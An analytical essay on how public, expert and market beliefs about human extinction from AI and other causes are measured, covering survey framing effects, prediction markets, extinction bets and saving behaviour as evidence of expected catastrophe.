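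| Nuclear war | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% | 56% | 12% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 35% | 19% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% | 19% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 12% | 18% |
| A volcano or tsunami | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% | 5% | 19% |
| The bees dying out | 11% | 11% | 13% |
| A zombie apocalypse | 3% | 3% | 2% |

This is almost the reverse of the ordering in the 2022 forecasting tournament, where both experts and superforecasters thought AI much more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. The British public seems to rank AI much as the American public does. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Britons' main concerns were climate change (58%), nuclear weapons (42%) and pandemics (37%), with AI well behind climate change and nuclear weapons.

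The ranking also shows that the 53% figure overstates how many Americans are convinced that AI will kill everyone. Because humanity can go extinct only once, anyone who thinks AI will more likely than not cause the extinction must also think AI is the most likely cause, and should pick it from any list of three. At most 16% of Americans held that view in August 2025. So when 53% called the destruction of humanity by AI likely ten weeks later, roughly two-thirds of them probably didn't mean that extinction from AI had a better than even chance. Some may have meant a disaster short of extinction, some may have used "likely" loosely, and some may expect AI to start the nuclear war they picked from the list.

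The 12% who chose a religious apocalypse may not mean extinction, as a forecaster would. A Christian who expects Christ to return may believe that human history will end without believing that humanity will go extinct, and may look forward to that end. Psychologists led by Matthew Billet developed the End of World Beliefs Scale to tell such beliefs apart, and used it with 1,409 American adults. It measures how soon people think the world will end, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think God or another supernatural power will, how much personal control they feel they have over it, and whether they think it will be good or bad.

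Some respondents expect a religious end or a welcome one. When they give a high probability of "the end of the world", it doesn't imply fear or give them a reason to support a treaty on nuclear weapons or AI. This matters most when researchers ask about extinction from any cause without saying what counts. If one respondent in eight includes the Last Judgment, the mean can rise a great deal, particularly since a believer may be certain of it. Naming AI as the cause excludes most of these answers, though perhaps not those from people who see the machines as part of a divine plan.

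### Believing it without making it a priority

In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. 25% of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't rank AI as an important issue. The headline's claim that they "don't care" goes too far, because people can care about many issues outside their top two.

If 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely and 25% thought so without prioritising AI, only about 2% did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. About 4% of all voters prioritised AI without expecting extinction, or roughly one in eighteen of the remaining voters. Those who expected AI to wipe out humanity were therefore barely more likely to treat it as a leading political issue, and some of those who did prioritise it may have been thinking about jobs.

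SmarterArticles cites a march through London in February 2026 as an example of the same gap between belief and action. About 300 people came to what PauseAI called the largest protest ever organised specifically about AI safety. But someone who gives extinction a 50% chance has little reason to march if they think one more person would make no difference. The blog also notes that AI wasn't among the 16 subjects in Gallup's March 2026 survey of American worries. Respondents couldn't choose a subject that wasn't listed, so the survey doesn't show how much they worried about AI.

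People seem to worry more about harms they can already see. In a survey about technology in general, YouGov found that 84% of Americans were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on personal privacy, while 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Critics of AI-risk campaigners fear that talk of extinction will draw attention away from present harms.

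In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) report three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

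This is good evidence against the idea that fear of extinction displaces other fears. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a survey respondent can be very concerned about everything at once, while parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space. An experiment that made participants divide a fixed budget among the harms would be a stricter test. If a few headlines can raise stated concern about catastrophe, some of the concern that pollsters recorded in September 2026 came from that week's headlines and may have faded with them.

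### Percentages against "1 in X"

People's probability estimates can depend heavily on the answer format, even though numbers should be less ambiguous than words. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament, some answered in percentages, while others saw the odds of some rare events and then completed the phrase "1 in X". The second group's estimates were almost a million times lower.

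A factor of a million is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million, or between 400 million expected deaths and 400, which is fewer than die on the world's roads in a few hours. No disagreement between experts and superforecasters in the tournament was nearly that large. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, said that the team had thought little about this framing effect when designing the tournament and that its size surprised them all.

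The people who answered in percentages may have given numbers far above their beliefs, because most people use only whole numbers on a percentage scale, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. Suppose 100 people all believe that the chance of extinction is one in a million. Forty-five round it down to 0%, forty-five write 1% to acknowledge that it's possible, and ten have no idea what to write and choose 50%. The median is 1%, ten thousand times what everyone believes, and the mean is about 5.5%.

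Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (1999) showed in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* that real people, like the ten in the example, often say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they don't know, without intending a number. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, deals with this by asking some of the people who answer 50% whether they think the event is as likely as not or are just unsure. Surveys about extinction could easily do the same. This follow-up question would have been useful at Harvard, where the median answer before Soares's talk fell in the range labelled as a coin flip.

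The "1 in X" format has the opposite defect. If X has to be a whole number, respondents can't give a probability between 50% and 100%, such as 70%. The format also invites stock phrases such as "one in a million", which people use to mean "practically never". Few people could say whether they would rather write a million, ten million or a billion, but going from a million to a billion takes only three more zeros and makes the estimate a thousand times smaller.

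Examples given in a question can also affect the answers. When people estimate an unfamiliar quantity, they tend to start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from various causes. They told some participants that about 50,000 died in motor accidents and others that about 1,000 died from electrocution. Those given the electrocution figure gave lower estimates for the other causes.

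A person who has just read that a familiar danger has odds of 1 in several hundred thousand may decide that extinction must be less likely, and write 1 in ten million. Percentages can also act as an anchor. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that a percentage scale draws people towards the range from 1 to 99.

### Format or examples?

The experiment changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the published difference doesn't show which mattered more. Readers of the announcement disagreed about this. One thought the effect would survive with hardly any examples, because in everyday life people see percentages for events with a serious chance of happening, such as an election victory, and odds for events that hardly ever happen, such as a lottery win. To this reader, a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low and a 1-in-1,000 chance sounds high, though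 they are equal. Many people may just want to say that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and use whatever number expresses that in the format they are given.

Another reader expected the examples to matter more, offered to bet on it, and proposed two new versions of the question that would separate the causes.

| | Mostly common examples, or none | Mostly rare examples |
|---|---|---|
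| **Answer in percentages** | The original percentage question | Proposed: a coin landing tails, 50%; dying from lightning, 0.0003%; a random newborn becoming US president, 0.00001% |
| **Answer as "1 in X"** | Proposed: a coin landing tails, 1 in 2; a die landing on 5, 1 in 6; dying in a car accident, 1 in 100 | The original "1 in X" question |

If the format is responsible, people who answer as "1 in X" should give tiny numbers even after reading about coins and dice. If the examples are responsible, people who answer in percentages should give tiny numbers after reading about lightning and presidents. Both could contribute. Testing this on a few thousand people would be cheap. Until someone does, the result is better evidence that the public's estimates are unstable than that the "1 in X" format lowers them.

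### Which answer is closer to what people believe?

The low answers do not necessarily reflect what people really believe. The examples teach people how small probabilities work, but they also suggest that extinction is about as unlikely as being struck by lightning, which is in dispute.

Neither number fits well with the public's other answers. It would be strange for 27% of voters to call extinction from AI likely if Americans thought the chance was 1 in 20 million. If they thought it was 5%, it would be the most serious threat to life in most people's experience, and more than 6% of voters would presumably put AI among their top two issues. The 48% support for a pause doesn't help us choose between the two numbers, since people can want a pause to protect their jobs.

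The most likely explanation is that most people have never had a probability in mind. They may have a rough view such as "it could happen, but probably not", which fits 5% and 1 in 20 million equally well, and the answer format then determines how large a number they give. If so, no format can recover their true estimate, because they don't have one. Pollsters can still learn whether people think AI is more dangerous than an asteroid, or more dangerous than they thought it was last year, if they ask the same question in the same format each time.

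Researchers could improve their measurements somewhat by asking people to compare the chance of extinction with the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn, as in the test for Hubinger's probability, instead of asking for a number, so nobody would have to type a zero. The first urn could anchor people's answers, but researchers could measure this effect by starting different people with different urns.

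Health researchers have tried a simpler fix. In *Assessing Small Non-Zero Perceptions of Chance* (2011), Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Jürgen Maurer asked people for their chances of catching swine flu and of dying if they caught it. Anyone who answered between 0% and 1% got a second question with finer choices inside that range. Fewer people ended up at exactly zero, and the revised answers agreed better with their attitudes and reported behavior. But people who first answer 5% don't get the second question, so the method would correct false zeros but not inflated answers. People also have far more experience of flu than of extinction, so their beliefs about flu are more developed.

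Little research has tested how the answer format affects estimates of extinction risk itself. When the institute announced its tournament results in 2023, its employee described low-probability forecasting as "very little studied" and mentioned a project to remedy that. In 2024, Karger still told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's own numbers could be too high or too low. Researchers could ask people about rare events with known frequencies, see which format produces the most accurate answers, and then use that format for extinction. This would show which format helps people translate what they know into numbers, but not that they know anything about the chance of extinction.

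LEAP avoids part of the problem by also asking its public sample about milder disasters, for which the answers are large enough to state as ordinary percentages.

### Are experts affected too?

The institute's employee expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed views about the risks and superforecasters are used to converting between percentages and odds. A reader agreed but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the "1 in X" format lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of a thousand and experts' answers by a factor of ten thousand, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 would fall to 0.00038%, and the AI experts' 3% would fall to 0.0003%. The gap between the groups would nearly disappear, and the experts would be slightly less worried than the superforecasters.

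There is some evidence against such a large effect among superforecasters. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030. People who give answers that small aren't limited to the range from 1 to 99, so their higher figure for 2100 looks deliberate. The AI experts' 0.02% for 2030 is similar but weaker evidence about them. Both groups could still have been anchored by examples, because anyone can be influenced by a number they have just read.

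Grace's machine-learning researchers are the harder case, because many of them had hardly thought about extinction before the survey. In that respect they are more like the college graduates than the people who had spent months on a tournament. Grace replies that someone who believed in a tiny probability would have typed 0 or 1, but that doesn't help if the respondent had no number in mind until the percentage scale suggested one. Her team already assigns different wordings at random, so it could give a few hundred researchers the "1 in X" version in its next round at almost no extra cost.

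## Bets and prediction questions on extinction

Economists often trust bets more than surveys, because a careless bet can cost money. Bets on extinction are harder to arrange, because if extinction happens, the winners won't be alive to collect.

### A prize that nobody can collect

Suppose a prediction market sells a ticket that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct by 2100. For most events, the price of such a ticket roughly tracks the probability traders assign, because people who think the event is more likely than the price implies buy tickets and push the price up. But a ticket on extinction pays only if humanity goes extinct, when the buyer would be dead and unable to spend the $1. Even someone certain of extinction should pay nothing for it unless they plan to resell it beforehand. The price should therefore be close to zero, whatever traders believe.

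In practice, the price can stay well above zero because traders gain little by pushing it down. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money called mana, a market created by James Dillard put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2100 at 14% in June 2026. A trader sure that humanity will survive could buy the opposite ticket for 86 mana and receive 100 in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year. Most people have better uses for their mana.

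*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* points out that such prices behave like opinion polls because traders have so little to gain on either side. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* calls them "mana-weighted polls", since traders who spend more have more influence. Resale doesn't solve the problem, because someone who buys at 14% hoping to sell at 20% is betting that other traders will become more worried, which could happen even if the danger hasn't changed.

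(There is one odd exception. Under the rules of the Manifold market *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, only biological humans count as alive. A commenter noted that if everyone had been uploaded to computers by then, those who bet on extinction could collect their winnings.)

### What Metaculus forecasters say

Forecasters on the website Metaculus mostly compete for points and reputation. Its main extinction question is *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), and the answer is no if even one human is still alive. A separate question by lbiii (2024) asks whether AI will reduce the population to below 5,000. The other questions in the table concern disasters that would leave survivors, including *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018). All the figures date from late 2025.

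| Metaculus question | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Humans go extinct before 2100 | 1% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% |
| The population falls by at least 10% within five years, before 2100 | 35% |
| If a global catastrophe occurs, AI is the cause | 27% |
| If an AI catastrophe occurs, it reduces the population by 95% or more | 30% |
| If the population falls below 400 million by 2100, extinction follows within 20 years | 22% |

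As with the Brier score, forecasters score best on the extinction question by giving the lowest probability the site allows. In the comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a 2022 forum post that its author later updated, readers discussed a half-joking Metaculus comment that recommended this strategy. One reader replied that points awarded in 2100 hardly matter. Another estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus will still exist then, a 1% chance that a given user will be alive, and a 15% chance that such a user would still care. The product is about 1 in 10,000, so the points give forecasters almost no reason either to cheat or to be accurate.

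Forecasters can gain by misreporting their beliefs even on questions that resolve soon. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that Metaculus tournaments pay only the top few places. If everyone believes an event is 80% likely, a forecaster who says 99% will beat those who say 80% if it happens. If it doesn't, the forecaster will finish last, but would have won no prize for finishing in the middle either.

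The 1% forecast for extinction probably isn't just the result of people gaming the score. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also gave a median of 1%, and they had no reason to answer zero under reciprocal scoring. The 35% forecast for a 10% fall in population is harder to explain, since it is well above the tournament experts' 20% for a similar event. About 1,700 people answered the extinction question and only 413 answered the population question, so the two forecasts may come from quite different groups.

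Splitting the question can reduce the scoring problem. A 2018 series of Metaculus questions, by the same author as the 2022 post, first asks about the chance of a catastrophe and then asks how likely it would be to kill at least 95% of humanity. A 95% loss would leave about 400 million people alive, so someone could still score the forecasts. Only the final step, from 400 million people to none, still has the scoring problem.

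Multiplying the answers gave a much higher figure than asking about extinction directly. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compares a direct forecast of 0.3% for extinction with an implied 12.16% for a 95% fall in population. Weighting forecasters by their track records reduced the second figure to 3.66%. Because a 95% fall isn't extinction, we can multiply both implied figures by the 22% in the table, which gives chances of extinction of about 2.7% and 0.8%. This removes most of the gap between the weighted figure and the direct forecast. It isn't clear that the weighted figure is better, though, because in the 2022 tournament people with good short-run records gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-run risk.

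Changes in a forecast over time may be more informative than its level. Between June 2022 and September 2023, the weighted forecast of near-extinction from AI rose from 1.56% to 3.39%, while the forecasts for nuclear war and engineered pathogens stayed at 0.06% and 0.07%. A constant incentive to answer low can't explain why only one of these forecasts rose, although new forecasters joining could account for some of the rise.

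### Paying the pessimist first

A bet on extinction can work if the optimist pays at the start. The pessimist can spend the money before the predicted catastrophe, and if the world survives, repays it with interest plus a penalty for being wrong. Garett Jones called this an "uninsurance policy" on the economics site Econlib (2012). He suggested that a pessimist who receives $1 today should repay $2 after twelve years if they offer collateral, and perhaps $4 if they don't.

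The best-known bet is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" at that point.

To find the belief at which such a bet breaks even, let A be the payment now, R the inflation-adjusted repayment, T the number of years and r the annual return, after inflation, that makes a person willing to wait for a certain payment. If p is the probability that the world ends, the repayment is worth (1 − p)R/(1 + r)^T today. Setting this equal to A gives

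p = 1 − A(1 + r)^T / R.

At a 2% annual return, $100 grows to about $129 over the 13 years to 2030. The break-even probability is therefore 1 − 129/200, or about 35%. If money were the only motive, Yudkowsky's acceptance would imply that he put the probability of the world ending by 2030 at 35% or more, and Caplan's that he put it at 35% or less. The bet doesn't show how far from 35% either belief was, since Yudkowsky could accept it at 40% or 99%, and Caplan at 30% or zero.

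Even this bound depends heavily on r. At 4% the break-even probability falls to 17%, and at about 5.5% it reaches zero, so a more impatient borrower would accept the deal even if certain of survival.

Greg Colbourn, an investor who is very worried about AI, has since made two similar bets with shorter deadlines. The first is with Vasco Grilo, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* (2024), and the second is with Caplan, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). In both, Colbourn repays double, adjusted for inflation.

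| Bet | Paid at the start | Time to repayment | Real interest if repaid | Break-even probability at r = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | 13 years | 5.5% a year | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | 3.7 years | 21% a year | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | Under 4 years | At least 19% a year | About 46% |

Colbourn put the chance that he would never have to repay Grilo at 50%, just above the break-even figure. Grilo estimated the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million. His acceptance of the bet would suggest only that he put the risk over its full length at 46% or less, and his estimate for that period was about a millionth of that.

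### Is it just a loan?

Scott Sumner, another economist, asked Caplan how his bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. This objection undermines the 35% bound on both men's beliefs.

The formula compares spending money now with spending it later. If Caplan had instead invested his $100 at 2%, he would have $129 in 2030, which would be useless to him if the world had ended. The bet pays him $200 if the world survives and nothing otherwise, so it is the better investment whatever he believes about AI. Caplan described it as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. His acceptance implies an upper limit on his probability of doom only if he would otherwise have spent the money.

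The same reasoning applies to the borrower. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed from a bank at 2%, he would owe $129 in 2030 instead of $200. Extinction would cancel either debt, so the bank loan would be better however likely he thought extinction was. One critic told Colbourn that he should have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere and paid back about €15,000 after four years.

But cheap credit runs out. A person who has borrowed all they can from banks and still accepts 21% a year must have a strong reason to want money now. They may expect extinction, or they may just be short of cash. (Someone who expects AI to bring such abundance that debts no longer matter has the same reason to borrow, as *Loans are bets on doom* observes.)

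Colbourn had several reasons to accept the bet, any of which could have made it worthwhile to him at a probability of doom well below 46%. Banks had refused him a mortgage because his income was irregular, and loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year. He had Grilo's money sent straight to the protest group PauseAI because he thought it would do far more good in 2024 than at the end of 2027. He also expected his investments to more than double if humanity survived. Above all, he wanted to show publicly how serious he was.

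The lender risks default. If Caplan thinks Yudkowsky has a 20% chance of not paying even if the world survives, the expected repayment given survival is $160, and the break-even probability falls from 35% to 19%. One of Caplan's readers thought the most important question was whether both men or their heirs would remember the bet in 2030. Collateral protects the lender but makes the bet almost pointless for the pessimist, who has to lock up $200 to get $100. Colbourn considered offering his house but was told that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract.

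The stakes in the 2017 bet were also too small to reveal much. A hundred dollars over 13 years is less than $8 a year, which is little to pay for a public argument. Yudkowsky's explanation makes the bet even weaker evidence. He had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, while Caplan kept winning his, so he asked Caplan to bet on the survival of the world, hoping to exploit this pattern. He described the idea as humorous and said that it didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". The bet is therefore almost no evidence of whether he thought the world had a 35% chance of ending by 2030.

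A smaller bet may be better evidence of what Yudkowsky believes. A commenter on Caplan's announcement said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survived. Ignoring interest, that is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of *both* happening is below 1%. He could believe this because he expects such AI to destroy the world, or because he doubts that anyone will build it.

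Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and he takes this as a sign that they don't take their own view seriously. But someone who gives extinction a 50% chance might sensibly refuse to borrow that much, because they have the same chance of surviving and being bankrupt. Scrooge McDuck similarly argues that heavy borrowing is a bad strategy even for people who expect dangerous AI soon. A better test would offer the same person many small loans at different interest rates and record how the highest rate they accept changes when only extinction cancels the debt. The bond market involves far more lending, but few of its traders think about extinction when they set prices.

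### Betting on something that leaves survivors

To avoid the payoff problem, people can bet on an earlier or milder event and infer the chance of extinction from it. Scrooge McDuck has set up Manifold markets on different numbers of deaths caused by AI. The idea is that disasters often follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths reduces the probability by the same factor. If that holds for AI, we could use the prices for smaller disasters to estimate the chance that AI kills everyone.

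The 2008 questionnaire at the Oxford conference gives a rough check on whether people's beliefs follow such a curve. The median estimate for an AI disaster fell from 10% for a million deaths to 5% for a billion. Extending that curve to the whole population gives about 4% for extinction, close to the 5% that respondents gave. For nuclear war, the same method gives about 7%, but respondents gave only 1%.

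The method also fails if AI would kill very few people or everyone. Someone who expects a hidden, sudden takeover could assign a high probability to extinction and a negligible one to a disaster with a million deaths. Scrooge McDuck doubts that people know enough to be confident of this, but assuming a power law presupposes an answer to much of what worried people and sceptics disagree about. Traders also have to agree on which deaths AI caused, and the rules for a plague that someone designed with AI's help were still unsettled.

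Other bets are about economic change. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) was made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per person, adjusted for inflation, would rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it wouldn't. The break-even probability is 60/(60 + 240), or 20%, and both sides can expect to be around to settle the bet. The stakes are large enough that losing would hurt, though Ho put up $200,000 of the sceptics' money. Money would probably be worth less to MacAskill's side after such a boom, so they may need a probability somewhat above 20% to find the bet attractive.

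To estimate extinction risk from the bet, we also need the probability of extinction if explosive growth occurs. After the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median was 1% among superforecasters and 3% among experts, according to Hadshar. If we apply those figures to a 20% chance of explosive growth, the risk through this route is 0.2% or 0.6%. The threefold difference comes entirely from the survey answers. A pessimist who expects AI to kill everyone before it transforms the economy should bet with Moll against explosive growth.

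*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's $5,000 bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins if the world economy changes drastically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044, with Caplan as the judge. Karnofsky expects dramatic change but is undecided about its direction, so the bet doesn't show how likely he thinks disaster is. Separate bets on a boom and a collapse would show more, provided someone survived the collapse to pay.

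## Savings as a sign of expected catastrophe

People who expect a catastrophe have a reason to spend now, because money put aside for 2050 is useless to them if they die before then. Nearly everyone with an income decides how much to save, while few people bet on the end of the world. In the 1980s, the economist Joel Slemrod found that people saved less in countries and periods with greater fear of nuclear war. The effect he estimated across countries is larger than simple theory can easily explain. Beliefs about AI are even harder to infer from saving, because people who expect AI to take their job or make them rich also have reasons to change how much they save.

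### How much less should a pessimist save?

Suppose a person earns 100 now and nothing later, and has a probability p of living to the later period. There is no interest, and she isn't impatient. Spending an amount c gives her a satisfaction of ln c, which means that a 10% rise in spending is worth the same to her whether she is rich or poor. If she saves s, her expected satisfaction is

ln(100 − s) + p ln s.

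At the best choice of s, the last unit she saves costs her as much satisfaction now as she expects it to bring later, so 1/(100 − s) = p/s. Solving for s gives

s = 100p/(1 + p).

| Chance of survival | Saving |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50 |
| 95% | 48.7 |
| 90% | 47.4 |
| 50% | 33.3 |
| 10% | 9.1 |

A 10% chance of dying lowers her saving by less than three units. If the two periods are thirty years apart, this risk matches the lower end of Hinton's estimate for extinction within thirty years and equals an annual hazard of about 0.35%. A 5% chance, the median in Grace's 2023 survey, lowers her saving by only 1.3 units. The effect is smaller for someone who strongly dislikes uneven spending. With a standard utility function twice as curved as the logarithm, a 10% risk lowers saving only to 48.7 units.

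People save different amounts because of their age, pay, debts, children and temperament. These differences are much larger than the one or two points a researcher would look for as evidence of a belief about extinction.

### The doomsday clock and the saving rate

*Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) examined private saving in the United States after the Second World War. Slemrod took a standard equation for explaining saving and added a measure of how threatening nuclear war seemed. One measure was the "doomsday clock" of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose editors set its hands closer to midnight when they think a nuclear conflict is more likely. Another was an index of press coverage of nuclear war. He found a large and statistically significant effect on private saving in every test, but did not regard the tests as conclusive.

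He had good reason for caution, since neither measure records what savers believed. The clock reflects the opinion of a few editors, and press coverage can rise because of a film or a protest march. The editors also move the hands only every few years, so decades of data contain few separate changes in fear. Anything else that changed slowly over the same period, such as inflation or the generosity of pensions, could correlate with the clock by coincidence. An arms build-up could even move the hands closer to midnight and also affect household saving, by changing taxes and government borrowing. Reverse causation is less of a worry, since the saving rate presumably doesn't influence the editors.

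Slemrod's next study, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), compares nineteen countries using opinion polls, which come closer to savers' beliefs. The saving rate was about 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people expecting a world war was 10 points higher. A 1988 working paper gave the same estimate for twenty countries, so the result doesn't seem to depend on leaving one out.

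Nineteen countries is still a very small sample. A simple correlation across them has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, and one or two unusual countries can produce a correlation that large. The United States is an obvious candidate because Americans had exceptionally high expectations of nuclear war and one of the lowest saving rates in the industrial world. But easy consumer credit could explain the low saving just as well.

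### Is 4.1 points too much?

Suppose 10 in every 100 people go from being certain they will survive to thinking they have a 50% chance. In the example, each of them cuts their saving from 50 to 33.3, and the average for all 100 people falls by 1.7 points. For the average to fall by 4.1 points, each of the 10 would have to cut their saving to 9, which makes sense only if they think their chance of survival is about 10%.

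But the example makes people save half their income, which hardly anyone does. To make it more realistic, let the person also earn 80 in the later period if she survives. Her best saving is then

s = (100p − 80)/(1 + p).

She now saves 10 if she is certain to survive and 5.3 if she has a 90% chance, so a 10% risk of death cuts her saving almost in half. If ten people in a hundred switch to a 50% chance of survival, each of them would like to borrow 20. If they can, average saving falls by 3 points, which is much closer to Slemrod's figure. If nobody will lend to them, they can only stop saving, and the average falls by 1 point.

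An effect of 4.1 points is therefore possible, especially if everyone else is also somewhat more worried where more people expect war. In the version with a later income, the average would fall by 4.1 points if everyone's chance of survival fell by about nine percentage points.

A change over time provides a stricter test. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) cites Gallup polls on the chance of a world war in the next ten years. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put it at 50% or higher, and by 1989 only 29% did. If Slemrod's estimate also applied to changes within a country, this fall of 23 points should have raised the American saving rate by more than nine points. In fact, American households saved a slightly smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983. Other things also changed, but they would have had to offset all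 of that rise. Slemrod's estimate of 4.1 points probably includes lasting differences between countries that have little to do with fear of war.

### Asking the savers

Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett surveyed individuals instead of comparing countries, asking about both war and saving by telephone in April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings and more likely to be drawing them down. Greater fear also went with smaller increases or larger falls in saving, and with plans to save less relative to current saving. The link remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

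This is better evidence than the national figures because it compares each person's fear with that person's own saving. The psychological controls help address the possibility that gloomy people both expect war and neglect their finances. The results for changes in saving also help, since a lifelong fatalist might always save little but has no obvious reason to save less than the year before.

Events in a person's life are harder to rule out. Someone who has just lost a job may dip into their savings and also come to see the world as more dangerous. People who have spent their savings for other reasons may justify it afterwards by saying there might be no future to save for. Between April and October, Iraq invaded Kuwait and the American economy entered a recession, so people interviewed in October had new reasons to fear war and to be short of money. The safest comparison is therefore between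 people interviewed in the same month.

Even if fear does reduce saving, we couldn't infer from this how likely people thought they were to die. A nuclear war could wipe out banks, shares and houses but leave some of their owners alive, so even people who expect to survive have less reason to save. This may not have mattered much in practice, because Cold War surveys suggest that people mostly pictured complete destruction and did not expect to survive.

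Repeated surveys could settle some of this, but research on nuclear beliefs has seldom used them. Kause et al. (2026) systematically mapped the field and found renewed interest but no coherent research community, and only some evidence of a move beyond occasional one-off studies.

### When the heirs die too

So far the example has treated nuclear war like a heart attack, as something that stops the saver from spending her money. But a person who dies of a heart attack can leave her savings to her children. If she values their spending exactly as much as her own, her death alone doesn't reduce the value of saving, whereas extinction does because nobody is left to inherit. In the version of the example with no later income, the difference is as follows.

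| | Saving by someone with no heirs | Saving by someone who values an heir's spending as her own |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 50 | 50 |
| 10% chance of her own death | 47.4 | 50 |
| 10% chance of extinction | 47.4 | 47.4 |

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work this out for an unlimited number of periods. In each period, humanity goes extinct with probability M, and if it doesn't, each person dies with probability m, whatever their age. A selfish person therefore multiplies the value of next period's spending by (1 − M)(1 − m), the chance of being alive to enjoy it. This multiplier is called the discount factor, and a lower one means more impatience.

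A person who cares about her whole family line also counts the people born into it. If births occur at a rate b, the discount factor becomes (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). When births keep the family's size constant, (1 − m)(1 + b) = 1, so the discount factor is 1 − M, which depends on the risk of extinction, M, but not on her own mortality, m.

For example, suppose m is 1% a year and M is 0.1% a year, the value the Stern Review assumed. The selfish person discounts the future by about 1.1% a year, and the person who cares about her family line discounts it by 0.1%. If both come to believe that M is 1.05%, the annual hazard implied by Hubinger's floor, the selfish person's rate rises to about 2%, a little less than double, while the other person's rises more than tenfold. Fear of extinction should therefore be easier to detect among people who care about their descendants, provided they have few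 other reasons to be impatient.

Growiec and Prettner deliberately leave out every other source of impatience, which is a large omission. They note that models of whole economies usually assume a discount rate of around 5% a year, while a review of experiments on individuals found an average of about 33%, with massive uncertainty. Adding a percentage point for extinction risk would noticeably raise the 5% rate but barely change the 33% one.

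Growiec and Prettner also consider the "selfish gene" idea that one birth doesn't fully make up for one death, because a child carries only about half of a parent's genes. The parent's own mortality therefore keeps some influence even in a population of constant size, which puts most parents somewhere between the two columns of the table. This also suggests a test that Slemrod's national figures couldn't provide. If people save less because they fear for their own lives, the effect should be weaker among those who want to leave money to their children, but it shouldn't be weaker among them if the fear is of extinction.

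The paradox in the paper's title is that people who take extinction more seriously become more impatient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for people who believe a particular measure would work. Such people make saving harder to use as a proxy, because someone who lives frugally and gives everything else to a campaign group, as Colbourn did with the money he borrowed from Grilo, saves very little without spending more on himself.

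### Uncertainty about the risk itself

Evidence on ordinary mortality suggests another reason why saving is a poor guide to how likely a person thinks catastrophe is. Daminato and Gemmo (2025), in *Determinants and Life-Cycle Effects of Survival Ambiguity*, surveyed 12,833 Americans aged 20 to 80 about their chances of survival. Respondents distributed balls among bins standing for different probabilities, rather than giving only a single number. A person sure of a 90% chance would put every ball in one bin, while an unsure person would spread them out. On average, the balls a person placed deviated by about six percentage points from that person's own mean.

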